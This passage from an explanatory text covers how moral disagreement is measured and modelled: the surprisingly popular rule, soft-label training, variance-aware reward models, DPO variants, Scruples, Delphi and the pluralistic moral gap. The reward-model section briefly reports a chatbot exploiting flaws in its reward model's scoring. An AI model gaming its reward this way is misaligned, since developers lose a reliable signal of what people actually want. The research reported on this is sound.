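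The rule added little in this survey. Among philosophers who took a side, 67% accepted moral realism, against an average prediction of 53%. In a moral dilemma about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, about 90% would divert it, against an average prediction of about 70%. In both cases, the surprisingly popular answer was also the majority's answer. This is expected if people pull their estimates towards the middle, because a large majority is then always larger than predicted. The simple rule gave no single answer on the choice between three families of moral theory. Theories based on duty and theories based on character were both more popular than predicted, while theories based on consequences were less popular than predicted.

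### "Acceptable", with 40% against 28%

In the running scenario, the rule overturns the majority. Forty of the hundred raters say that reading the partner's messages is acceptable, but on average raters predicted that only 28% would, so "acceptable" wins. If individual predictions have a standard deviation of 20 points, this twelve-point gap is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. With five raters, the result would be much less stable, because about a third of the time four or five of them would say "wrong" and the rule would then pick "wrong".

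This verdict is correct in a model where people's votes depend on the moral truth. Suppose the act is equally likely to be wrong or acceptable, and that 90% of people would call it wrong if it were wrong and 60% if it were acceptable. If it is acceptable, 60% will say "wrong" and the average prediction will be about 73%, almost exactly as in the scenario. But this fit is no evidence that votes do depend on the moral truth. *Why is the surprisingly popular answer correct?* (Stuart Armstrong, 2017) illustrates the point with a secret decision to move Australia's capital to Melbourne. People who don't know about the decision would not answer differently because of it, so comparing votes with predictions could not reveal it.

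Some philosophers will object that the model makes no sense for morality. They would say that if snooping on these grounds is wrong, it could not have been acceptable if all the other facts were the same, so there is no second world in which people might have voted differently.

The model's "worlds" need only be possibilities that the raters can't rule out, so the model can apply even if moral truths could not have been otherwise. Mathematical truths could not have been otherwise either, and an experienced mathematician's hunch can still be evidence for a conjecture. The model does require moral intuitions to be evidence of something, and a non-cognitivist who rejects moral facts altogether will deny that there is a correct answer for the rule to find.

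**A moral truth that a minority sees.** On this reading, the forty raters have noticed something about trust or privacy that the other sixty have missed, and they know that most people miss it. Stefan Herzog, a decision researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, admires the SP rule because it lets a knowledgeable minority reveal itself by predicting that most people will disagree. Moral reformers often fit that description. Two cases of pluralistic ignorance described earlier also fit. Opposition to segregation among white Americans in 1968 and support for women's work among Saudi men were both more common than people thought, and many readers will think both views correct.

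But the rule would favour any view that has more supporters than people predict, including a prejudice that is spreading unnoticed. In the scenario where someone posts a partner's private messages for a laugh, 2% of raters say "acceptable". If the average prediction had been 1%, the rule would select "acceptable" even though the other 98% of raters didn't. A commenter on Armstrong's post raises the same worry about the claim that homeopathy cures cancer, since believers know they are outnumbered and other people may not realise how many believers there are. Armstrong replies that a fringe view won't be surprisingly popular if most people know about its supporters, but that doesn't help when the supporters are not widely known.

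**The forty may know a non-moral fact that the other raters don't.** For example, they may know how often suspicions of cheating turn out to be justified, or that many couples agree to read each other's messages. The rule is well suited to this case, because such facts resemble state capitals. Armstrong suggests that moral questions reduce in practice to what follows from widely shared moral criteria, and some people may well be better than others at working that out. A project can test this explanation by asking raters what they know, giving everyone the relevant facts and collecting the verdicts again. If most people then say "acceptable", the new votes are better evidence than the original gap between actual and predicted votes. If the votes stay at 60/40, those particular facts did not cause the disagreement.

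**A mistake about public opinion.** People who disapprove of snooping may say so more often than people who don't mind it, which would lead everyone to overestimate disapproval. Armstrong gives an example of how such a mistake can make the rule choose the wrong answer. A viral headline mocks a beauty queen for saying that Canberra is Australia's capital. Nobody changes their own mind, but everyone assumes that more foolish people will, so predictions for Canberra rise and the correct answer is no longer surprisingly popular. Likewise, if a news story about privacy-loving couples had raised the average prediction for "wrong" in the running scenario from 55% to 72%, the rule's verdict would have changed from "wrong" to "acceptable" even though no rater had changed her view of the act.

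The third reading needs the fewest assumptions. Researchers have repeatedly measured shared mistakes about public opinion, but nobody has shown that moral minorities who expect to be outnumbered are more often right. A project that collects both votes and predictions should therefore not use "acceptable" as the item's label. It should treat the twelve-point gap as grounds for reviewing the item, starting with the reasons the forty raters give.

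## Training a model on soft labels

Researchers who have chosen a number for each scenario can train a model to produce that number from the text alone, then use the model on scenarios that nobody has rated. The training method is the same whether the number is a vote share, an average credence or an average prediction.

### From a scenario to a loss

With two possible answers, each training step works like this:

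1. The model reads the scenario and computes a score, z, for "wrong". The score can be any number, positive or negative.
2. A fixed formula turns the score into a probability, q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score of 0 gives 50%, and higher scores give probabilities closer to 100%.
3. A *loss function* measures how far q is from the label, p.
4. The training algorithm changes the model's parameters slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss.

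The usual loss is the *cross-entropy*. For each possible answer, it multiplies the label's probability by the logarithm of the model's probability, and then reverses the sign of the total:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(k) × ln q(k)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(k) × ln p(k) splits this into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The first part, H(p), is the *entropy* of the label, which measures how evenly the label spreads probability over the answers. The second is the KL divergence from the label to the model's output. For a 60/40 label and an output of 72%, the two parts are the 0.673 and 0.033 from the earlier example of the logarithmic score. Training can't change the label, so it can lower the loss only by lowering the KL divergence, which is zero when the output equals the label.

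The algorithm needs to know how the loss changes as the score rises. When z rises, ln q rises at a rate of 1 − q and ln(1 − q) falls at a rate of q. The loss therefore changes at a rate of

−p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = q − p.

The *gradient* with respect to the score, z, is the output minus the target. If a model outputs 50% on an item with a label of 60%, the gradient is −0.10, so the algorithm raises the score. If it outputs 72%, the gradient is +0.12, so the algorithm lowers the score. The gradient is zero when the output is 60%, where z is ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41.

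### Votes, shares and majorities

A project can also train on one vote at a time without calculating any shares. The gradient is then q − 1 for a vote of "wrong" and q for a vote of "acceptable". If 60% of the votes are "wrong", it averages

0.60 × (q − 1) + 0.40 × q = q − 0.60,

which is the gradient for the soft label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove this for any number of answers. Individual votes have the same best output as the vote share, but they add noise to each step. The variance of that noise is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for the 60/40 item and about 0.02 for the 98/2 item.

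With the majority label "wrong", the gradient is always q − 1. This is negative whenever the output is below 100%, so the algorithm keeps raising the score as long as training continues.

More raters can make this worse. Suppose a dataset has many scenarios that the model can't tell apart, and 60% of the public would judge each one "wrong". With five raters per scenario, the majority label is "wrong" 68% of the time, so the model learns to output 68%. With 101 raters, the majority label is "wrong" about 98% of the time, so the model learns to output 98%. The extra raters make the labels more accurate as majority verdicts, but they move the model's output much further from the public's 60%.

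### What each label teaches

The table shows where training leads for the running scenario if the model can fit each label exactly.

| Label | Output for "wrong" | Score z | Lowest possible cross-entropy | KL divergence from the 60/40 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 60% | 0.41 | 0.673 | 0 |
| Average credence | 65% | 0.62 | 0.647 | 0.005 |
| Average prediction | 72% | 0.94 | 0.593 | 0.033 |
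| Majority | Approaches 100% | No limit | 0 | No limit |

The lowest possible loss falls as the output moves away from the vote, because a more lopsided label has less entropy. A developer who compared the four models by each one's loss on its own labels would therefore rank them in reverse order of how well they describe public opinion. Testing all four against real votes would reveal the mistake.

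Training can average out errors that vary from one scenario to the next, because a model gives similar outputs for similar scenarios. But the model learns any error that raters make consistently, such as estimating shares too close to 50% or overestimating how many people condemn snooping.

If a model is trained on similar scenarios, half labelled with vote shares of 60% and half with average predictions of 72%, it will output 66%, which is neither the vote share nor the average prediction. A project that collects both kinds of label should tell the model which kind each label is, so that it can learn to give either number on request.

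### Labels made from five votes

Even a correctly labelled vote share is noisy when it comes from only a few raters. If the public splits 60/40 on a scenario, five random votes give the following labels.

| Votes for "wrong" | Soft label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% |
| 1 | 20% | 8% |
| 2 | 40% | 23% |
| 3 | 60% | 35% |
| 4 | 80% | 26% |
| 5 | 100% | 8% |

The labels have a standard deviation of 22 points but average 60%, so the model can still learn the right share from enough similar scenarios. But a large model that sees the same scenarios many times can memorise each label, including its noise.

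The noise also makes test results look worse. A perfect model, which outputs 60%, has an average KL divergence of 0.117 from labels made of five votes, and a model that outputs 72% has an average of 0.150. The difference of 0.033 is the second model's true divergence, but it is small compared with the noise, so detecting it takes many test items or many votes on each.

### Answers that come in order

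Cross-entropy doesn't account for the order of the answers. Suppose a scale runs from "very wrong" through "somewhat wrong" and "somewhat acceptable" to "very acceptable", and raters split 60/40 between the first two. One model outputs 50%, 30%, 20% and 0%, and another outputs 50%, 30%, 0% and 20%. Both have the same cross-entropy because the label gives no weight to the last two answers. But the second model's mistake is larger, since it predicts that a fifth of people will find the act very acceptable.

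Wasserstein distance, which Chung and colleagues used for their photographs of faces, distinguishes the two models. At each point between neighbouring answers, it compares the model's total share below that point with the raters', then adds up the absolute differences. The first model is 0.3 steps from the raters and the second is 0.5.

Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, used this distance for ordered scales in a competition on predicting disagreement. For unordered answers they used *Manhattan distance*, which sums the absolute difference between the two probabilities for each answer. They chose these measures partly because earlier work had found that cross-entropy can give counterintuitive results as a test score.

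When votes are few, absolute differences have the drawback of favouring the median label over the average one. On the 98/2 item, five raters are unanimous 90% of the time, so a model that predicts 100/0 has an average Manhattan distance of 0.04 from the label, while one that correctly predicts 98/2 has 0.07. Wasserstein distance has the same weakness. Squaring the differences in cumulative shares before adding them up makes the average label score best and still takes the order of the answers into account.

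### From photographs to text

Much of the current work goes back to *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, by Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019). To build a dataset called CIFAR-10H, they asked online workers to sort 10,000 tiny photographs into ten categories, such as cat, dog or truck, and collected 511,400 judgements, about 51 for each photograph. They then trained eight kinds of image network on the distribution of workers' choices for each photograph, and trained the same networks on single labels for comparison.

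Training on the human distributions raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on photographs of the same kind, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on much less familiar ones, such as zebras for which the correct label was "horse". Cross-entropy against the correct labels fell by 29% and 38% respectively. The networks trained on human distributions were much less confident when they were wrong, and only slightly less confident when they were right. In a related test, training on randomly drawn votes worked about as well as training on the full distributions, as expected mathematically.

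Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared more kinds of label on the same photographs, with ten training runs for each. Two of these need no information about disagreement. *Label smoothing* takes a little probability from the single label and spreads it evenly over the other answers, and *mixup* blends pairs of photographs and their labels.

| Training labels | KL divergence from human votes | Accuracy | Correlation between model's and raters' uncertainty |
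|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.575 | 85.7% | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 0.473 | 85.9% | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 0.399 | 88.2% | 0.25 |
| Vote shares | 0.356 | 86.9% | 0.39 |
| One vote, redrawn on each pass | 0.352 | 87.0% | 0.39 |

Mixup reduced KL divergence about 80% as much as vote shares did, and had the best accuracy. Much of the benefit of soft labels on these measures therefore comes from discouraging overconfidence in general. Only vote shares improved the score in the last column, which measures whether the model is unsure about the same photographs as people are. This benefit matters more for a moral dataset, whose purpose is usually to find out which acts are contested.

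*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to text. In the ChaosNLI dataset, annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In POPQUORN, they rate how polite a message is. The third dataset is a subset of CIFAR-10H with extra weight on ambiguous photographs. The researchers took features from existing models and trained only a small network on top, so that the labels would be the main difference between the two versions. They ran each version ten times.

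| | ChaosNLI | POPQUORN | CIFAR-10H subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 3,113 | 3,700 | 1,103 |
| Raters per item | 100 | 6.7 | 50 |
| Accuracy, majority labels | 51.8% | 52.0% | 78.5% |
| Accuracy, soft labels | 55.3% | 52.0% | 78.1% |
| KL divergence, majority labels | 0.367 | 0.430 | 0.596 |
| KL divergence, soft labels | 0.319 | 0.361 | 0.406 |
| Fall in KL divergence | 13% | 16% | 32% |
| Rise in uncertainty correlation | 119% | 24% | 40% |

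Soft labels improved accuracy significantly on ChaosNLI and made no significant difference on the other two datasets. Singh and colleagues report that KL divergence fell by 32% on average, but their results give an average of about 20%, and 32% is the figure for the photographs alone. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' did rise by 61% on average, mostly because of ChaosNLI, where it rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak. With only 6.7 raters per item and five possible answers, sampling noise could explain a good part of the remaining KL divergence on POPQUORN.

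Singh and colleagues also mistakenly write that the reversed KL divergence loss, D(q‖p), is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most popular answer. Both directions are lowest when the model's output equals the label. The choice between them matters only when a model can't match every label and has to compromise.

Majority labels are most harmful when one verdict is usually in the minority. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes models that detect arguments with unstated parts. Annotators often disagree about whether such an argument is present, and majority voting tends to label these cases "none". A model trained on soft labels found 71% of the implicit arguments, compared with 61% for one trained on majority labels. The researchers call the results preliminary, and the two models had different training objectives. Moral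 datasets could have the same problem. For example, if 40% of raters condemned each of a hundred acts, the majority labels would record no condemnation.

### The 2025 competition

Fifteen teams submitted predictions to Leonardelli and colleagues' competition, the third in a series called Learning with Disagreements. Its two tasks were to predict the distribution of answers to each item and to predict each annotator's answer. The table gives the best result on each dataset for the first task, where lower is better. The constant guess uses the most common distribution in the training data for every item.

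| Dataset | Distance | Best system | Constant guess | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, yes or no | Manhattan | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Manhattan | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.676 |
| Sarcasm, from 1 to 6 | Wasserstein | 0.746 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Paraphrase, from −5 to 5 | Wasserstein | 0.983 | 3.231 | 3.350 |

Systems improved most over the constant guess on sentence inference and paraphrase. The same four people had annotated all the items in these two datasets and written explanations, which the most successful systems used. The irony dataset is closer to a typical crowdsourced moral dataset, with 506 annotators and about five votes per item. The best system on it was only 19% better than the constant guess.

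The irony result is less disappointing after accounting for sampling noise. With two answers, Manhattan distance counts each error twice, so 0.422 means that the predicted share was off by about 21 points on average. But on a 60/40 item with five votes, even a prediction of the true share would miss the observed share by about 17 points on average, so nobody could have got close to zero on the contested items.

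The three best teams overall predicted each annotator's answer and then built the distribution from these predictions. The winners fine-tuned a language model and put as many of an annotator's earlier answers as possible into its prompt. These examples helped a lot, while the annotator's age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. All the annotators in the test were also in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions for new people.

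### From verdicts to preferences

Developers of chatbots often ask raters which of two replies is better instead of asking for a verdict. They use the answers to train a *reward model*, which gives each reply a score, and then train the chatbot to write replies with high scores. The standard reward model, known as Bradley–Terry, assumes that the probability of a rater preferring the first reply is

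1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. This is the formula from the start of the section, with the difference between two scores in place of z. Suppose a user admits to reading a partner's messages, and 60% of raters prefer a reply that calls this wrong to one that doesn't. The soft label is 0.60, and training brings the difference to 0.41. With a hard label, training would keep increasing it. For a pair on which raters divide 98/2, the soft label gives a difference of 3.89.

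Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, object that a single score per reply can't distinguish replies that everyone considers almost equally good from replies about which raters have strong and opposite preferences. The difference in scores can be small in both cases.

One remedy is to give each reply an average reward, r, and a standard deviation, s, which represents how much people's opinions of it vary. The probability of preferring the first reply then depends on

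(r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²).

However, comparisons alone can't determine these numbers, because multiplying every r and s by ten leaves the ratio unchanged. Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels per reply, which record whether it clears a low threshold for quality and whether it clears a high one. For example, if the thresholds are −1 and +1, a reply with an 84% chance of clearing the first and a 16% chance of clearing the second has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2, so opinion is more divided.

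They tested this on four datasets in which several raters had compared the same replies. The table gives a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, after training on two of the four datasets.

| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| One score, majority labels | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| One score, soft labels | 71.7% | 79.4% |
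| Average and spread, no extra labels | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Average and spread, best source of extra labels | 82.1% | 83.8% |

Soft labels alone helped in one case and hurt in the other. The extra labels made a larger difference, but they came from another reward model or from DeepSeek's language models, not from people. Part of the gain may therefore come from information about good replies that those models supplied, rather than from a better account of human disagreement.

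When Fang and colleagues trained a chatbot against the reward models, it soon began to exploit flaws in the scoring if the reward model had been trained on majority labels, or had a spread but no extra labels. The judge in this test was again a reward model.

### Matching the share or weighting by it

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. To calculate a reply's reward, it divides the chatbot's current probability of writing that reply by its probability when training began, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by a constant, β. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes two ways to use soft labels in DPO.

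In *conservative* DPO, the loss is the cross-entropy with the soft label as the target, so training on a pair stops when the chatbot's implied preference matches the share, here 60%. The paper proposes a *geometric* version, which multiplies the difference in reward by 2p − 1. This factor is 0.2 for a 60/40 pair, 0.96 for a 98/2 pair and zero for an even split. The chatbot therefore learns little from contested pairs, but the loss keeps falling until it is certain of the majority's reply, so it doesn't learn to reproduce the share.

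The argument for the geometric version is that a chatbot usually writes the reply to which it assigns the highest probability. In a simulation with 100 possible actions, conservative DPO reproduced the training data, including a cluster of common but poor actions, and its most likely action was one of these. The geometric version put more weight on better actions. The argument assumes that one reply really is better and that the labels are evidence of which one. If 40% of people sincerely prefer the other reply, a model that learns always to give the majority's choice never reflects their preference.

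The geometric version also did better in the experiments with language models, particularly when most labels showed only modest confidence. But the labels came from PaLM 2-L, a Google language model, which estimated how likely one reply was to be better than the other, so they are closer to one rater's credences than to the shares of people who would prefer each reply.

### Rewards with more than one peak

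Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning in 2024. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), the method replaced the single reward score with a distribution and treated differences between people as part of what the model should learn. A reward with an average and a spread still has only one peak, so it poorly describes two opposed camps.

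*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes using several reward functions at once, so that the share of functions that score one reply above another matches the share of raters who prefer that reply. With ten equally weighted functions, six would give the higher score to the reply that condemns snooping, and four would give it to the other. Developers don't need to know which rater gave which answer, and they can train a separate chatbot on each function.

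*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that can give a reply a reward distribution of any shape. In the paper's illustration, 100 scores sampled for one reply fell into several clusters. One conventional reward model gave that reply the same score every time, while another's scores formed a single narrow peak. The clusters look like opposing verdicts, but one example can't show that they correspond to real groups of people.

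### When disagreement is a mistake

Critics of soft labels worry that some disagreement is just error. Raters misread scenarios, press the wrong button or click at random to finish sooner, and a model trained on their votes learns to predict these errors.

Random answers distort soft labels most where people nearly all agree. If a tenth of raters answer at random, a 60/40 item becomes 59/41, which hardly matters. On the 98/2 item, the share of "acceptable" answers rises from 2% to 6.8%, more than three times the true figure. Majority labels would remove this noise.

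Peterson and colleagues screened out careless workers by showing an obvious photograph after every twenty and excluding anyone who got more than a quarter of the obvious ones wrong. A project that collects moral judgements can't exclude people for rejecting obvious verdicts without removing dissent. It can instead check attention with factual questions about the scenario, such as whose messages the person in it read.

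The VariErr dataset, which supplied the sentence-inference items for the 2025 competition, is designed to separate error from disagreement using annotators' reasons. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label, giving 1,933 explanations. In a second round, they judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. If an annotator rejects her own earlier answer, it was probably a slip. If she stands by it and others find the reason acceptable, the disagreement is more likely to be real. This method works less well for moral verdicts, because people may reject a reason when they don't share the values behind it. Asking raters to review their own answers would still catch slips.

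### The price of more votes

Useful soft labels can come from just a few raters per item. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh simulated small groups of raters by drawing votes from CIFAR-10H. Training on soft labels made from only five votes gave a cross-entropy of 0.586, compared with 0.728 for majority labels made from all fifty or so. Training on the same five votes one at a time did slightly better, at about 0.56. Individual votes did better than soft labels in all twelve small-group comparisons, but none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests.

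A project could collect one vote on each of 5,000 scenarios instead of five votes on each of 1,000. The average gradient is the same either way, and the model sees a wider range of situations. The main risk is memorisation. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh redrew each photograph's vote only every fifty passes, cross-entropy was 0.669, compared with 0.503 when they redrew it on every pass. They did not test the trade-off between votes and items. Each test item still needs several votes to measure how divided people are.

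Another way to save money is to ask each annotator for more information. Sugiyama and Uchida found that classifiers improved when each hard label came with the one or two most likely alternatives, even when every alternative got the same fixed weight. Listing alternatives doesn't help when "wrong" and "acceptable" are the only answers.

Language models can also supply cheap annotations, but these need checking. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to estimate how offensive different age groups find a set of comments, aiming for intervals that contain the true group average at least 90% of the time. Intervals based on the model's annotations alone did so 12% of the time, or 13% when the model was told to answer as a member of the group. Correcting the annotations with a small sample of human ratings raised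 this to 95%. The method estimates averages over many texts, so it could show that a model misjudges a group, but it doesn't produce a label for each scenario.

### Modelling each rater

A soft label records how many people gave each answer but not who they were. The alternative is to keep every rater's answers and train the model to predict them individually. The winning teams in 2025 did this, then averaged the predictions to get the share of raters giving each answer.

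Predicting each rater's answers is difficult when each has labelled only a few items. One design shares most of the network across raters but gives each rater a separate final layer, trained only on that rater's answers. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) instead represents each rater as a list of numbers. The model adds this list to its representation of the text and uses the same final layer for every rater. During training, the lists for raters who give the same answer to an item become more similar, so one rater's answers can help the model predict another's.

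They tested both designs on offensive language, irony and toxic language, and measured performance by the *F1 score*, averaged over raters. The F1 score combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct.

| Dataset | Majority label for everyone | Separate final layers | Shared final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
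| Irony | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| Toxic tweets | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |

Separate layers predicted individual raters worse than a model that ignored their differences. The shared layer did better than both, but beat the majority model by at most three points. In the 2025 competition, only the winning team predicted individual answers about irony significantly better than a constant guess.

Individual predictions can still be useful when the rater pool doesn't resemble the public. Suppose 90% of older people and 40% of younger people would say "wrong", and 80% of the raters are older. The vote share is then 80%, but if only 40% of the public is older, the public's share is 60%. A project can reweight the predictions to get 60% if it knows who gave each answer, but not if it stored only the 80%. The reweighting assumes that the younger raters answer as other younger people would, which may be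 the weakest part of the estimate when there are few of them.

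## Moral judgement models and the spread of human verdicts

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) was an early attempt to predict how people divide over moral questions. It collected 32,766 anecdotes from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole and 626,714 verdicts from readers' comments. Readers can blame the anecdote's author, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. In one anecdote, the author shut the door on a salesperson before he could speak, and all seven readers who gave a verdict blamed the salesperson.

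Lourie and colleagues kept the count for each verdict on an anecdote and had models predict each verdict's share. The median anecdote has eight verdicts, and a few have thousands. They also made 10,000 shorter items by pairing actions from the anecdotes and asking five crowd workers which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five judged it less ethical to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

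### A divided public or an unsure model

A model that outputs 60% for "wrong" may be predicting that 60% of people will say "wrong", or that there is a 60% chance that nearly everyone will. Lourie and colleagues separate the two by having the model output a positive number for each possible answer, instead of a probability. These numbers define a *Dirichlet distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible vote share. If there are two answers, with numbers a and b, the first answer's average share is a/(a + b), and a larger total a + b means that the model is more certain of the share.

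| Output | Average share for "wrong" | Chance that five raters split 3–2 for "wrong" | Chance that all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 60, b = 40 | 60% | 34% | 9% |
| a = 0.6, b = 0.4 | 60% | 12% | 51% |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the output gave to the actual vote count. If five raters split 3–2, the first output has a loss of 1.09 and the second has 2.15. If all five say "wrong", the second output does better, with 1.07 against 2.49. Over many items, the model can learn when to expect raters to split and when to expect them to agree, even if it can't yet predict which verdict they will agree on.

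The method needs at least two votes on some items. With a single vote, both outputs give "wrong" a probability of 60%, so they have the same loss. A project that collects only one vote per scenario, to cover as many scenarios as its budget allows, could not distinguish the two outputs.

### Estimating the best possible score

No model can get a cross-entropy below 0.673 on an item that splits raters 60/40, so a test score means little unless we know the lowest possible score. Lourie and colleagues therefore use the votes to estimate the score of a hypothetical perfect forecaster, who knows the true split for every item but not how particular raters will vote.

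The difficulty is that a few votes can make people look more united than they are. If five raters all say "wrong", a forecast of 100% has a loss of zero, but five such votes are also quite likely when the true share is 90%. The method deals with this in three steps:

1. It fits a distribution of true shares to the whole dataset.
2. It updates that distribution for each item with Bayes' rule, using the item's votes.
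3. It averages the perfect forecaster's loss over the shares that remain plausible.

Suppose that every share was equally likely beforehand, as in Dawes's formula. After five votes for "wrong", the probability density of a share t is 6t⁵, and the expected loss is

∫ −ln t × 6t⁵ dt = 1/6, with t running from 0 to 1.

Even a perfect forecaster should therefore expect a loss of about 0.17 on this item. In simulations with only three raters per item, the method's estimate of the lowest possible cross-entropy was off by about 1%.

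The table compares four ways of training RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, using cross-entropy on the development data.

| Training target | Anecdotes | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1.043 | 0.578 |
| Vote shares | 1.027 | 0.570 |
| Every vote as a separate example | 1.045 | 0.570 |
| Vote counts with the Dirichlet method | 1.027 | 0.570 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.735 | 0.495 |

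Vote shares did as well as the Dirichlet method, so the small gain over majority labels seems to come from using all the votes. The Dirichlet method's advantage is that its output contains more information. Treating every vote as a separate example didn't help on the anecdotes, probably because the few anecdotes with thousands of verdicts dominated the training.

The model was much further from the best possible score on the anecdotes than on the pairs. On the anecdotes, always guessing the overall mix of verdicts would score roughly 1.13, and the model covered about a quarter of the distance from that score to the best possible score of 0.735. On the pairs, it covered about 60% of the distance from a 50/50 guess to the best possible score. Lourie and colleagues suggest that the model had more trouble understanding long stories than making basic moral judgements. Today's models read long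 stories far better, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

### What Delphi learned about agreement

Delphi is a model that gives short moral verdicts on everyday situations. It labels "helping a friend" good and "helping a friend spread fake news" bad. Its developers first described it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), and the latest published account is *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). The developers trained Delphi on 1.7 million examples from earlier datasets, about 1.5 million of them from *Social Chemistry 101*.

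That dataset includes workers' estimates of how many people would agree with each rule of thumb, but Delphi's training apparently did not use them. Jiang and colleagues list the action, the situation, the wording of the judgement, the whole rule, and a label of positive, discretionary or negative as what they took from the dataset. They don't mention using predicted agreement as a target for the model or to filter the examples. If so, a rule that its labeller expected almost nobody to accept could have influenced Delphi as much as one she expected everyone to accept.

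In some of the examples, Delphi had to say whether society agrees with a statement. The developers used rules of thumb as statements that society accepts, and reversed their judgements to make statements that it rejects. "It is kind to protect the feelings of others" became an example of agreement, and "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" became one of disagreement. The answers came from what one worker had written, not from a count of how many people agreed.

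The other sources added little information about disagreement:

- The ETHICS dataset had deliberately left out divisive subjects, such as mercy killing and capital punishment.
- For *Moral Stories*, workers wrote one moral and one immoral action to order, so the labels were fixed before anyone judged the actions.
- *Scruples* supplied only 28,296 comparisons between two actions, for a mode that the developers did not intend people to use. Delphi did not learn from the vote counts on the anecdotes.

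The "discretionary" label means that a choice is up to the individual, so it doesn't show how much people disagree. People can agree unanimously that a choice is discretionary, and they can split 60/40 over whether an act is wrong when hardly anyone thinks it is a matter of personal choice.

Leaving out disagreement suited the developers because they were following a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to collect many people's judgements and look for shared patterns. But the people whose judgements they collected were mostly educated white Americans. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critical response to Delphi, points out that all the source datasets drew partly or wholly on Reddit.

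We can also learn little about contested cases from Delphi's accuracy of 92.8%. Three crowd workers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided whether it counted as correct. If evaluators went by their own verdicts on the running scenario, "it's wrong" would count as correct about 65% of the time and "it's okay" about 35%. Delphi could not have scored higher by reporting that people are divided.

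### The pluralistic moral gap

More recent studies test whether a general-purpose model's verdicts vary as much as people's. Russo and colleagues collected r/AmItheAsshole posts from the second half of 2024. They had a language model rewrite each post as a plain dilemma, then kept only the 7.2% that the model never recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, an average of 32 each.

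The researchers collected as many verdicts on each act from each model as people had given, then measured the absolute difference between the human and model shares of "acceptable" verdicts. For example, if 40% of the human verdicts and 94% of the model's verdicts were "acceptable", the difference would be 0.54. GPT models averaged about 0.25 and Claude models about 0.28. A panel that mixed answers from all the models did best, at 0.22. Telling a model to answer as a forum user of a certain age and gender did no better than the best plain prompts.

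These averages are less impressive than they look. The researchers divided the dilemmas into five groups of almost equal size by the size of the human majority, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. If majorities are spread evenly within each group, a program that ignored the text and always answered 50/50 would average 0.25, and so would one that always gave the majority's verdict.

The models' verdicts were close to people's when at least 90% of people agreed, but the match got worse as consensus fell. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the difference between models and people rose to about 0.34 for GPT models and 0.30 for the panel. The models often gave one verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable".

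The models' explanations also drew on fewer values. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Russo and colleagues call these differences in verdicts and values the *pluralistic moral gap*.

Their remedy, *Dynamic Moral Profiling*, gives the model a different set of values each time it answers. The researchers first measured how often people mentioned each of 60 values when discussing a topic. For each answer, they drew a few values at random, with common ones more likely, and told the model to judge the dilemma by them. One prompt about the partner's messages might stress honesty and the next autonomy, which could lead to opposite verdicts.

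This reduced the average difference from 22 percentage points to 8, and from 31 points to 5 on the most contested dilemmas. A version based on six broad moral foundations, such as care and fairness, did not help, so the specific values seem to matter, not just the variety in the prompts.

The values came from people's explanations in the same dataset used for testing, so the study doesn't show how well the method works on a topic without such explanations. The five-point result is also surprisingly good, because with 32 answers per dilemma, even a model with exactly the right probability would miss the observed share by about seven points on an evenly divided dilemma through chance alone. The contested dilemmas may have had more verdicts than average, which could explain the result, but the figure needs checking. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

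### Choosing who gets a kidney

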